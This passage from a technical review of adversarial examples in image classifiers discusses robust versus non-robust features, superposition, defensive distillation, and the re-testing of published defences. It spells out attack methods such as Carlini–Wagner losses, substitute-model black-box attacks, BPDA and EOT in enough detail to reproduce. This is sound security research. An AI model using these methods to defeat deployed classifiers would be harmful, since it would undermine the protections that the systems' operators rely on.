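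Gabriel Goh asked whether robust features could have leaked into the perturbed images. A robust feature might have a value of 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker might be able to change it by 0.1. With random targets, half the images labelled "cat" are cats with a value of 1.1 and half are dogs with a value of −0.9. Their average is 0.1, and for images labelled "dog" it is −0.1. The feature now has a weak but consistent correlation with the assigned label, and a network could learn the true classes from it. In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Goh trained a linear classifier on each of the two CIFAR-10 sets, using only ten provably robust features. After training with random targets, it classified 23.5 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, so robust features could explain part of the full network's 63.3 per cent. With fixed targets it got 6.81 per cent, which is worse than guessing.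 Goh concluded that the result for fixed targets was better supported, and Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed that version to rule out leakage.

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019), Eric Wallace questioned whether the perturbations were needed. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, and it reached a test accuracy of 63.1 per cent. He then took the 18,768 training images that it misclassified and labelled them with its wrong answers, leaving the images unchanged. A new network trained only on these images reached 49.7 per cent on the ordinary test set. In another experiment, he used a network trained on handwritten digits to label photographs of clothes, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on these labelled photographs classified 91 per cent of real digits correctly.

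Wallace explains the result as distillation, in which one network learns from the outputs of another. The wrong labels depend on what the original network has learned, so the new network can partly recover this from them. Engstrom and colleagues agree that this is distillation but deny that it is a rival explanation. If the original network calls a horse on grass a frog because it associates green backgrounds with frogs, the new network will learn the same association, which is useful on real photographs. They argue that if the perturbations had exploited only useless features, the new network could not have learned to classify photographs from them. Wallace's experiments still weaken the result as evidence about adversarial perturbations in particular, since a new network can learn just as well from another network's ordinary mistakes.

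### Adversarial examples that are bugs

The most direct challenge came from Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that appear to contain no useful features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, attacked a ResNet-18 while training ten more networks of the same kind from different starting weights. At each step, the attack moved the image in the direction

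$$-\Big(\nabla_x L(f,x,t)+\tfrac1{10}\sum_{i}\nabla_x L(f_i,x,y)\Big),$$

where f is the network under attack, t is the target class, y is the correct class and the fᵢ are the other ten networks. The first term makes f choose the target class, and the second keeps the other networks on the correct one. Nakkiran then tested the results on freshly trained networks and repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets. The last two columns show how often a network trained on the relabelled images gave ordinary test images their true class or the next class on the list.

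| Attack (Nakkiran) | Fools the attacked network | Fools a fresh network | True class | Next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, l-infinity 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, l-infinity 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, l2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, l2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the attacked network almost every time, but they rarely transferred to other networks, and a new network trained on the perturbed images learned almost nothing about the true classes from them. It learned from the visible content instead, and assigned most test images to the class listed after the correct one. Some adversarial examples are therefore bugs in an individual network, and removing all non-robust features from the data would not necessarily eliminate them.

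He also showed that a network can become fragile even when its training data have, on any reasonable definition, no non-robust features. Each image was entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight noise on each pixel, and 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white, a linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. He trained a ResNet-18 until it fitted 99.9 per cent of the 10,000 training images, wrong labels included. It then failed on almost all test images when each pixel could change by 0.01, although it had been robust after one pass through the data. As in Tanay and Griffin's experiment with noise images, overfitting made the network fragile.

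Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing a model's bugs will not be enough to make it robust. Other adversarial examples could still be bugs. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples do not transfer to other networks and that a new network trained on them does not learn to classify ordinary images, which fits the relation they had found between transfer and learning. This result is partly built into the construction, because Nakkiran selected perturbations that other networks ignore, and a new network is unlikely to learn much from something that similar networks ignore.

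The replies also stressed that, with fixed targets, networks learn the non-robust association with the label better than the robust one. That was true in the original experiment, by 43.7 to 16.2 per cent. In Nakkiran's replication with ordinary PGD and an l-infinity budget, the robust association was learned better, by 40.4 to 23.7 per cent. The perturbations still contained the information, but which patterns a network learns better seems to depend on the attack and the training settings.

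### Are the features real?

Critics have also questioned the definition of a useful, non-robust feature. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, constructed a feature that meets the definition by adding a useless, fragile pattern to a useful, robust one. The sum correlates with the label because of its robust part, but an attacker can reverse it through the fragile part, which contains no information about the class. Nakkiran called the definition vacuous because for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the real data.

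Ilyas and colleagues accept Goh's point about the definition, but argue that their experiment rules out such mixtures as the explanation. An attack on a mixed feature would change only its useless part. With fixed targets, the useful part would then point to the wrong class, and the new network would fail on ordinary images, which it did not do.

Ang Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features are useful for anything other than predicting labels. They tried them in three kinds of training that do without labels:

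- contrastive learning, in which a network learns to match altered copies of the same picture;
- masked image modelling, in which it fills in hidden parts of a picture;
- diffusion models, which learn to remove noise.

Non-robust features were of little use in any of the other training methods, whereas robust features and ordinary images worked much better. The researchers conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of training. This limits the claim that perturbations contain real features of the world, but it doesn't affect the original claim about classifiers, because Ilyas and colleagues define usefulness as correlation with a label. The perceptual manifolds measured by Salvatore and colleagues raise a similar doubt, since they include far more patterns than the natural images of a class do.

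### Superposition in two dimensions

Another explanation attributes the fragility to how a network stores its features. Here, a "feature" is something the network represents, not just any function of the image. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often treat a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with 500 activations can have at most 500 directions at right angles to each other. When a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, some of their directions must overlap.

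Take a layer with two dimensions and three features, whose directions are v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1) and v₃ = (−0.6, 0.8). If the features have strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃, the layer's activation is h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃. The network reads feature j by taking the inner product of h with v_j:

$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. Here v₃ has an inner product of −0.6 with v₁ and 0.8 with v₂, so each unit of feature 3 lowers the reading of feature 1 by 0.6 and raises the reading of feature 2 by 0.8.

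Suppose the network has to report which feature is strongest.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths in the original input | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Network's readings | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Strengths after the attack | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Network's readings | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.12 |

The attacker has changed only feature 3, but the network now outputs feature 2, even though feature 1 is still the strongest. In a three-dimensional layer with perpendicular feature directions, the readings after the attack would have been 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, and the output would have stayed correct. A network can usually tolerate interference because ordinary inputs activate only a few features, but an attacker can activate combinations that ordinary inputs never contain.

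### Toy networks and attacks on them

Nelson Elhage and colleagues suggested a link between superposition and adversarial examples in 2022. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues ran the most detailed test in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026). They trained small networks on a task like the one above, in which each input contains evidence for several classes and the network must name the class with the most. One layer had fewer dimensions than there were classes, which forced the class directions to overlap, but the networks still reached over 95 per cent accuracy. Because a sum determines the true class, the researchers could recompute it after every attack and count as errors only answers that didn't match it.

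They proved that the most effective l2 perturbation for moving such a network from class j to class k is proportional to

$$W_e^{\top}(w_k-w_j),$$

where the columns of W_e are the directions that the inputs take in the layer, and w_j and w_k are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. In the example with three features, the best perturbation for moving from feature 1 to feature 2 is proportional to (−1, 1, 1.4). Its largest part goes to feature 3, which has nothing to do with either class, and a perturbation with a length just over 0.05 is enough.

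The perturbations that PGD found pointed in nearly the predicted direction. Their average cosine similarity with the prediction, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This confirms the formula but is weak evidence that superposition causes the vulnerability. In a linear network, the formula gives the input gradient of the difference between two class scores, and PGD would follow that gradient with or without superposition.

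A better test is to remove the superposition. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples at any perturbation size tested. Any perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the true class. In another experiment, the researchers forced one class direction to be perpendicular to the rest. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs.

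To study transfer, Stevinson and colleagues changed how often the inputs for different classes were active together. Networks arrange their features so that those that often occur together interfere less. When the inputs were independent, networks with different starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When the inputs for pairs of classes were active together, 33 per cent did. When the inputs followed a cyclic pattern that linked every class to its neighbours, the networks learned almost the same arrangement, and 98 per cent of attacks transferred. Stevinson and colleagues also proved that two networks whose arrangements differ only by a rotation or reflection have the same best attacks. This offers an explanation of transfer that does not require the perturbation to contain useful information about the target class.

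### Superposition in image classifiers

In image classifiers the evidence is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image in small patches, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack that pushes an image from one class to another would change the scores of the remaining classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 with a 2-dimensional layer but only 0.16 with a 10-dimensional one. The 2-dimensional layer also reduced accuracy on clean images to 58.7 per cent, compared with 89.3 per cent for the 10-dimensional one.

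Strong weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, had a similar effect in networks without a narrow layer. As it reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. But most CIFAR-10 classifiers have many more dimensions than classes in their last hidden layer and are still easy to fool. Overlap between class directions is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of their vulnerability, though features in earlier layers may still overlap. Stevinson and colleagues call superposition sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability.

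Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, make the stronger claim that superposition may be the primary cause. Their small networks compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then try to reconstruct them. They varied the amount of superposition across 30 networks by changing how often the features were active. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, except for a dip where the networks stored features in pairs that point in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and an ordinary network had about twice as much interference between features as a robust one.

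Nobody has a method for varying superposition in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis compared ResNet-18 networks that others had adversarially trained on ImageNet at different strengths. For each network, they trained sparse autoencoders to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active features at a time. The reconstructions were more accurate for more robust networks, which they take as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage of a network, PGD examples also activated 351 of the autoencoder's features on average, compared with 126 for clean images.

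Gorton and Lewis know of no other way robustness could improve the reconstructions, but the account by Ilyas and colleagues suggests one. If adversarial training makes a network stop using non-robust features, the network has fewer features to represent, and its activations should be easier to reconstruct. The same change would then make the network robust and reduce superposition, and superposition would not have been the cause of the earlier fragility.

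### A test between the two explanations

Both explanations have to account for the network that learned from cats labelled "deer". Ilyas and colleagues argue that the perturbation adds faint patterns that real deer also have, and that the new network learns them. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbation activates interfering combinations of individually useful parts of the network, but they do not work this out in detail.

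The three-feature example shows that their suggestion requires the new network to have the same overlaps as the attacked one. After the attack, the strengths are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, and the experimenter labels the input "2". A new network with room for all three features would learn to label inputs "2" when feature 1 is strongest, and would then fail on ordinary inputs. A new network with the same overlaps as the attacked one would have readings of 0.44 and 0.48, which are consistent with the label, and would go on to classify ordinary inputs correctly. Like Goh's mixed feature, the interference has a useful part and a useless one. Ilyas and colleagues' argument against mixed features therefore applies to superposition too, unless the two networks share the same overlaps.

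Researchers could test this by training networks with different amounts of superposition on the same relabelled images. If the perturbations contain real but fragile patterns, a network with little superposition should still learn the true classes. If they work through interference, the network should learn the shifted labels instead, as networks did from Nakkiran's examples. Experimenters can vary superposition in toy networks by widening a single layer. But a wider image classifier may also use the extra room to represent more features, so the test can't be run on image classifiers until there is a way to control superposition directly.

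## Defensive distillation

Most attacks find adversarial examples by following the input gradient, so a defender might try to shrink the gradient without knowing why the examples exist. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). Their method left the architecture unchanged and reduced accuracy very little. On handwritten digits, it cut one attack's success rate from 95.89 to 0.45 per cent. Less than a year later, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Carlini and Wagner modified the attack and raised its success rate against the same defence to 96.4 per cent.

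### Training at a high temperature

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced distillation as a way to train a small network to imitate a large one. The small network learns from the probabilities the large network assigns to each class, known as soft labels, which contain more information than the correct class alone. For a badly written 7, the soft label might be 60 per cent "7" and 40 per cent "1", which shows that the image resembles both digits.

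The softmax function turns a network's class scores, or logits, into probabilities. Distillation adds a temperature T to it:

$$F_i(x)=\frac{e^{z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_{l}e^{z_l(x)/T}},$$

where zᵢ is the logit for class i. With logits of 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities are 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 per cent at T = 1, but 34.0, 33.3 and 32.7 per cent at T = 100. A high temperature flattens the probabilities without changing their order.

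Defensive distillation uses the same architecture for both networks:

1. Train a first network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as 20 or 100.
2. Run it on every training image at that temperature and record its probabilities as soft labels.
3. Train a second network on the soft labels at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature to 1 and use the second network as the classifier.

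Papernot and colleagues expected soft labels to stop the second network from fitting its training images too tightly, and so to make its output vary less around each image. They also differentiated the softmax with respect to the input numbers. In simplified form, the result is

$$\nabla_x F_i=\frac1T\,F_i\Big(\nabla_x z_i-\sum_l F_l\,\nabla_x z_l\Big).$$

For fixed logits, a higher temperature T means a smaller gradient, because the gradient contains a factor of 1/T. But the finished classifier runs at T = 1, which removes this reduction. "Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks" offers the intuition that the weights would retain the lower sensitivity, but leaves a formal analysis to future work.

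### The reported success rates

The researchers tested the defence with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which some of them had helped to invent. JSMA uses derivatives to pick the pixels whose change would most favour a chosen wrong class, and changes each of them by a large amount. The attack could alter up to 112 input numbers per image. For each network, the researchers took 100 test images and tried to get each one classified as each of the nine wrong classes.

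| Training (Papernot and colleagues) | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| Distillation, T = 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| Distillation, T = 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| Distillation, T = 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| Distillation, T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points at every temperature, but the gradients shrank. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the average size of the gradient's entries was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 8 of the 10,000 test images, compared with 7,908 after distillation at T = 100. Papernot and colleagues took this as evidence of a smoother classifier. They also thought it unclear how an attacker could exploit knowledge of the defence, because existing attacks were designed to be nearly optimal against any model.

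### Why the gradient disappears

The argument from the factor 1/T assumes fixed logits, but training changes them. At T = 100 the softmax divides the logits by 100, so the network has to make them about 100 times as large to fit its labels. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this on MNIST, where the absolute values of the ten logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

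When the temperature returns to 1, the logits stay large and the softmax saturates, giving one class a probability of almost exactly 1 and the others almost exactly 0. Suppose an ordinary network's logit for the correct class is 5 higher than its logit for the next most likely class. That second class then has a probability of about e⁻⁵, or 0.7 per cent. In a distilled network the gap would be about 500, and the second class's probability about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or 10⁻²¹⁷.

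Neural networks usually run in 32-bit arithmetic, in which the smallest positive number is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. Software normally subtracts the largest logit from every logit before computing the exponentials, so the largest exponential is 1. If a class's logit is more than about 104 below the largest, the computer rounds its exponential to zero.

The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to logit i is Pᵢ − yᵢ, where Pᵢ is the probability of class i and yᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. After rounding, this is 1 − 1 = 0 for the correct class and 0 − 0 = 0 for every other class. The chain rule multiplies these zeros by the derivatives of the earlier layers, so the input gradient is zero and FGSM returns the image unchanged. With a logit gap of 70, the gradient would be tiny but not zero, and FGSM could still use its signs.

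At T = 100, a gap of just over 1 in an ordinary network is enough to produce this rounding, but at T = 5 the gap has to be almost 21. This fits the attack's lower success at higher temperatures.

Two results suggest that most of the protection came from the enlarged logits rather than the soft labels. Distillation at T = 1 uses soft labels but doesn't enlarge the logits, and it gave almost no protection in the original experiments. Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, trained a single network on ordinary labels at a high temperature, then set the temperature to 1. They found it as accurate and as resistant to attack as a distilled network on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

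Enlarging the logits can't by itself remove adversarial examples, because multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change which class scores highest on any image.

### Repairing the attack

Papernot and colleagues had computed JSMA's derivatives from the saturated probabilities. The attack's original version used the logits, which don't saturate, but it also failed on distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner explain that this version failed because it treats all changes in the logits as equally important. If a pixel raises the target class's logit by 10 and the least likely class's by 15, the attack rejects that pixel, even though the least likely class has no chance of being predicted. The larger logits in distilled networks make this flaw worse.

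Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack by dividing the logits by T before applying the softmax, which turns a gap of 500 back into a gap of 5 and restores the gradient. They also simplified the rule for choosing pixels. Against an MNIST network distilled at T = 100, the repaired attack succeeded on 96.4 per cent of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86 per cent and changed 45 pixels. They note that the comparison is not entirely fair, because they made their changes to beat the distilled network.

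A longer paper by Carlini and Wagner (2016), *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, avoids the softmax altogether. For a target class t, their l2 attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t}z_i(x+\delta)-z_t(x+\delta),\,-\kappa\Big).$$

With κ set to 0, the second term is the gap between the target's logit and the highest of the others, and it is zero once the target's logit is at least as high. The constant c weights this term against the size of the perturbation, and the attack searches for a suitable value of c. They built similar attacks for the l-infinity norm and for the number of pixels changed. All three attacks succeeded on 100 per cent of images, with or without distillation, so the useful comparison is how much each image had to change. The table gives the average change for randomly chosen target classes, with pixel values on a scale from 0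 to 1.

| Change needed (Carlini and Wagner) | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 length | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Largest change to any value | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |
| Pixels changed | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |

Distillation had hardly moved the decision boundary on MNIST. Papernot and colleagues had reported that an attacker must change about nine times as many pixels to fool a distilled network, but with the better attack the number rose by only a fifth. Carlini and Wagner also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success fell rapidly as the temperature rose, but the average l2 distance to an adversarial example was almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05).

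Carlini and Wagner's conclusion that distillation added "almost no value" fits the CIFAR-10 results less well, because the l2 and l-infinity distances there rose by about 80 per cent. Soft labels may have reduced overfitting in that network, which was 98 per cent accurate on its training images and 80 per cent on new ones. The gain is still small in practice, because the average l-infinity change of 0.023 is about 6/255, within the usual limit of 8/255, even though the attack had to produce one particular wrong class.

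### Attacks through a substitute model

An attacker can also get round the missing gradient without restoring it. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues, a group that included four of the defence's five inventors, attacked classifiers whose weights and training data they could not see. They could only submit an image and read the label that came back.

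The attacker starts with a small set of images, gets the target's labels for them, and trains a substitute network on those labels. Next, the attacker takes the derivative of the substitute's output for each image's assigned class and moves every pixel by 0.1 according to the sign of the derivative at that pixel. This produces new images in the directions in which the substitute's output changes fastest. The target labels the new images, and the attacker retrains the substitute on the enlarged set. Each round doubles the number of images, so 100 starting images become 6,400 after six rounds. Finally, the attacker runs FGSM on the substitute and submits the resulting images to the target.

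The researchers tried this on a digit classifier that an online service, MetaMind, had trained for them. Their substitute started from 150 images and was 81.2 per cent accurate, yet MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24 per cent of the adversarial examples made with it. When they started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, the figure was 78.72 per cent. The perturbation budget was large, at 0.3, which is more than nine times 8/255.

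They then distilled their own MNIST networks at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. FGSM failed when they computed it directly on the distilled networks but succeeded at every temperature when they computed it on a substitute. They trained the substitute on the target's labels in the ordinary way, at T = 1, so its softmax did not saturate and its gradient remained usable.

The version of the paper published in 2017 calls defences of this kind "gradient masking", a term that *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) credits to Papernot and colleagues. They applied it to any method that produces a model without useful gradients, such as a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by comparing it with stored examples and has no gradient to follow. They argued that hiding the directions in which a model is sensitive does not make it less sensitive, and that an attacker can discover those directions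 by other means. Later researchers classed vanishing gradients, which distillation produces, as one of three kinds of obfuscated gradient.

Carlini and Wagner also transferred adversarial examples from an ordinary network to a distilled one. They raised κ, a parameter in their loss, to make the attack continue until the target class led by a wide margin. With κ at 40, all of the examples transferred. A κ of about 20 was enough between two ordinary networks, so distillation made transfer harder but didn't prevent it.

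### Does distillation stop untargeted attacks?

Katzir and Elovici argued in 2019 that distillation is highly effective against untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong class, and fails only against targeted ones. Their argument uses the derivative Pᵢ − yᵢ. An untargeted attack raises the loss for the correct class, whose derivative is 1 − 1 = 0. A targeted attack lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class, whose derivative is 0 − 1 = −1, which gives the attacker a strong gradient. In their experiment, a network distilled at T = 30 to tell two handwritten digits apart resisted ordinary FGSM but not a targeted version. They credit Ross and Doshi-Velez with first observing this difference.

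The derivation correctly describes the gradient but does not show that the network is robust to untargeted attacks. With two classes, every misclassification is also a targeted one, so the images that fooled their network also count as successful untargeted attacks. With more classes, an attacker can target each wrong class in turn and keep the result closest to the original image. Carlini and Wagner did this for distilled networks and succeeded every time, with average l2 distances of 1.7 on MNIST and 0.36 on CIFAR-10. The substitute attack also used ordinary, untargeted FGSM.

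The two papers also disagree about simple targeted attacks. Carlini and Wagner ran FGSM with a target class and found that the gradient was almost always zero. Software may explain the difference. A program that rounds the target's probability to zero before taking its logarithm loses the gradient, whereas one that computes the log-probability in a single step gets a gradient of −1. But rounding can't be the whole explanation, because Carlini and Wagner report that FGSM still failed after they divided the logits by T, and they could not say why.

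Katzir and Elovici conclude more broadly that a network cannot block targeted attacks without losing its ability to learn, because the attacks and learning use the same strong gradient. However, a strong gradient at the logits does not guarantee that a small change to the image will reach the target class. Adversarially trained networks can learn, and small perturbations fool them much less often.

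Later tests support Carlini and Wagner's diagnosis. *TEAM* (2020) found that distillation blocked JSMA, FGSM and other older attacks but gave only marginal protection against attacks that don't rely on the softmax gradient. The inventors revised the method, and *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) describes the revised networks as less prone to gradient masking. Some papers still make the original claim. *Adversarial Attacks on Image Classification Models* (2023), for example, describes distilled networks as less sensitive to adversarial examples and better suited to security-sensitive uses.

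## Twenty-two published defences re-tested by adaptive attacks

Defensive distillation was one of many defences that failed once attackers adapted to them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-tested nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and traced the apparent robustness of seven to unusable gradients. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested thirteen newer defences and weakened all of them, although the inventors had already tested most with attacks that were meant to be adaptive.

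### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that follows from the way a defence is built. They distinguish three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because the defence contains an operation with no useful derivative or because of numerical errors. Thermometer encoding, which turns each colour value into a string of ones and zeros, has this effect.
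- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next because the defence makes random choices. Cihang Xie and colleagues, for example, proposed resizing and padding each image at random before classifying it.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients shrink towards zero or grow out of control, usually because the defence performs a long chain of computations before the network classifies the image. PixelDefend, for example, uses a model of what ordinary pictures look like to replace each image with a more probable one nearby.

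The table compares the accuracy under attack that each defence's inventors reported with the accuracy measured in the re-test. The l-infinity budget is 0.031 (about 8/255) unless otherwise noted.

| Defence (Athalye and colleagues) | Images | Reported | Re-tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
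| Local intrinsic dimensionality, a detector | CIFAR-10 | no accuracy cited | 5% |
| Input transformations, such as image quilting | ImageNet, l2 budget | over 60% | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | no accuracy cited | 0%, later corrected to 0.1% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, l2 budget | 70% or more | 55% |
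| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10 | claim upheld | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, budget 0.015 | 16% | 15% |

The two defences whose claims survived were both forms of adversarial training, and neither obfuscates gradients. The detector's inventors told Athalye and colleagues that they had intended it only as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defence.

Of the other seven defences, only Defense-GAN partly withstood the attacks. It uses a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into an image of a digit, and replaces each input with the closest image the generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own images. On average, these were only 1.46 times as far from the original images as the examples needed to fool an undefended network. A perfect version of the defence would leave them unchanged,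 and the classifier would mislabel them. The real version searches for the closest image imperfectly, and often turns them into images that the classifier labels correctly. A different attack succeeded 45 per cent of the time, so the defence's success in the other 55 per cent of cases may owe more to errors in the search than to the idea behind the defence.

### Thermometer encoding and BPDA

Thermometer encoding was a response to the linear explanation of adversarial examples. Its inventors wanted to stop a network from responding to each colour value in a nearly linear way. For a value x between 0 and 1 and an encoding with l levels, the k-th entry of the code is

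$$\tau(x)_k=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x>k/l,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With ten levels, a value of 0.66 exceeds the first six thresholds and becomes 1111110000. The network receives these ten numbers instead of the original value.

Each entry jumps from 0 to 1 at its threshold and is flat elsewhere, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. The chain rule multiplies the network's other derivatives by these zeros, and the input gradient disappears. A small change to the input can still change the code. Raising a value from 0.68 by 8/255, to 0.711, changes its code from 1111110000 to 1111111000, and the network may react strongly to the extra 1.

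Thermometer encoding's inventors wrote their own attack for it, called logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA). A network using the encoding had 50 per cent accuracy under this attack, and 80 per cent if it had also trained on the attack's adversarial examples.

Athalye and colleagues attacked the same defence with backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the defence exactly as it is to get the network's answer and the loss. When working back through the layers to compute the gradient, the attacker replaces the unusable part with a similar function that has a useful slope. For thermometer encoding, the replacement is

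$$\hat\tau(x)_k=\min\big(\max(x-k/l,\,0),\,1\big).$$

A value of 0.66 gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.06, followed by four zeros. Rounding these numbers up gives the thermometer code again. (The paper's formula rounds them down, which would give all zeros and is evidently a slip.) The first six entries have a slope of 1 and the rest a slope of 0, so the approximate gradient for this colour value is the sum of the loss's derivatives with respect to the first six entries. The attack raises the value if this sum is positive and lowers it if negative.

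This is only a rough guide. For example, it ignores the seventh entry, which would be the next to change if the value rose. But PGD takes many steps and runs the real encoding again at each one. Steps too small to change the code add up until the value crosses a threshold, and the attack can then respond to the real network's new loss. Athalye and colleagues found that using the smooth function in both the forward and backward passes was many times less effective, presumably because the attack then optimises against a different network.

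BPDA reduced the accuracy of the network without adversarial training to 1 per cent at a budget of 0.015 and to zero at 0.031. It reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained version from 80 to 30 per cent, well below the 47 per cent that ordinary adversarial training achieved without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the weakness of LS-PGA, because a network trained only on examples from a weak attack does not learn to resist a stronger one.

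Many defences that process the image before classification are even easier to approximate. A denoiser should return an image close to its input, so BPDA can treat it as a function that returns its input unchanged, with a slope of 1. This avoids differentiating the long computation inside PixelDefend, and BPDA reduced its accuracy from 46 to 9 per cent.

### Random defences and EOT

Xie and colleagues' defence enlarges a 299-by-299 image to a random size of up to 330 pixels per side, then places it at a random position in a 331-by-331 frame of zeros. Each time, it picks a new one of the 12,528 combinations of size and position, so a perturbation computed for one combination may fail on the next. Xie and colleagues tested an attack on a small, fixed set of combinations, which reduced accuracy to 32.8 per cent. They dismissed an attack on a larger set as "computationally impossible".

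Expectation over transformation, or EOT, doesn't need to cover every combination. The attacker wants a perturbation that works on average over the random choices, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

Here t is a random transformation, and t₁ to tₙ are fresh samples that the attacker draws at every step.

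Averaging helps because the random effects partly cancel. Suppose the gradient for one colour value averages 1 but varies between samples, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. A single sample then has the right sign only 58 per cent of the time, while the average of 40 samples has it 90 per cent of the time. That is accurate enough to guide an attack that adjusts thousands of colour values over many steps.

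Athalye and colleagues counted an attack on this defence as successful only if the network misclassified the image in ten runs out of ten. EOT still reduced accuracy to zero and always made the network output the wrong class they had picked at random. They also attacked image quilting, which rebuilds a picture from small patches of clean images. Quilting is both random and non-differentiable, so they combined EOT for the randomness with BPDA for the missing derivative. Quilting's inventors replied that the defence might be stronger against attackers who do not know exactly how the quilting works.

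### A correction to the 2018 results

One re-test contained an error. Guneet Dhillon and colleagues had proposed stochastic activation pruning in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2018). The method randomly sets some of a trained network's activations to zero, mostly the small ones, and scales up the rest. It makes r random draws from a layer, and each draw picks neuron j with a probability pⱼ equal to that neuron's share of the layer's total activation. The neuron survives if at least one draw picks it, which has a probability of

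$$q_j=1-(1-p_j)^{r}.$$

The published defence uses as many draws as the layer has neurons and averages the network's output over several runs. Carlini's re-implementation left out the averaging, which would have lowered ordinary accuracy below the published 83 per cent, so he doubled the number of draws to compensate. In a wide layer, a neuron of average activation is then dropped about 14 per cent of the time instead of 37 per cent, so the version he attacked was much less random.

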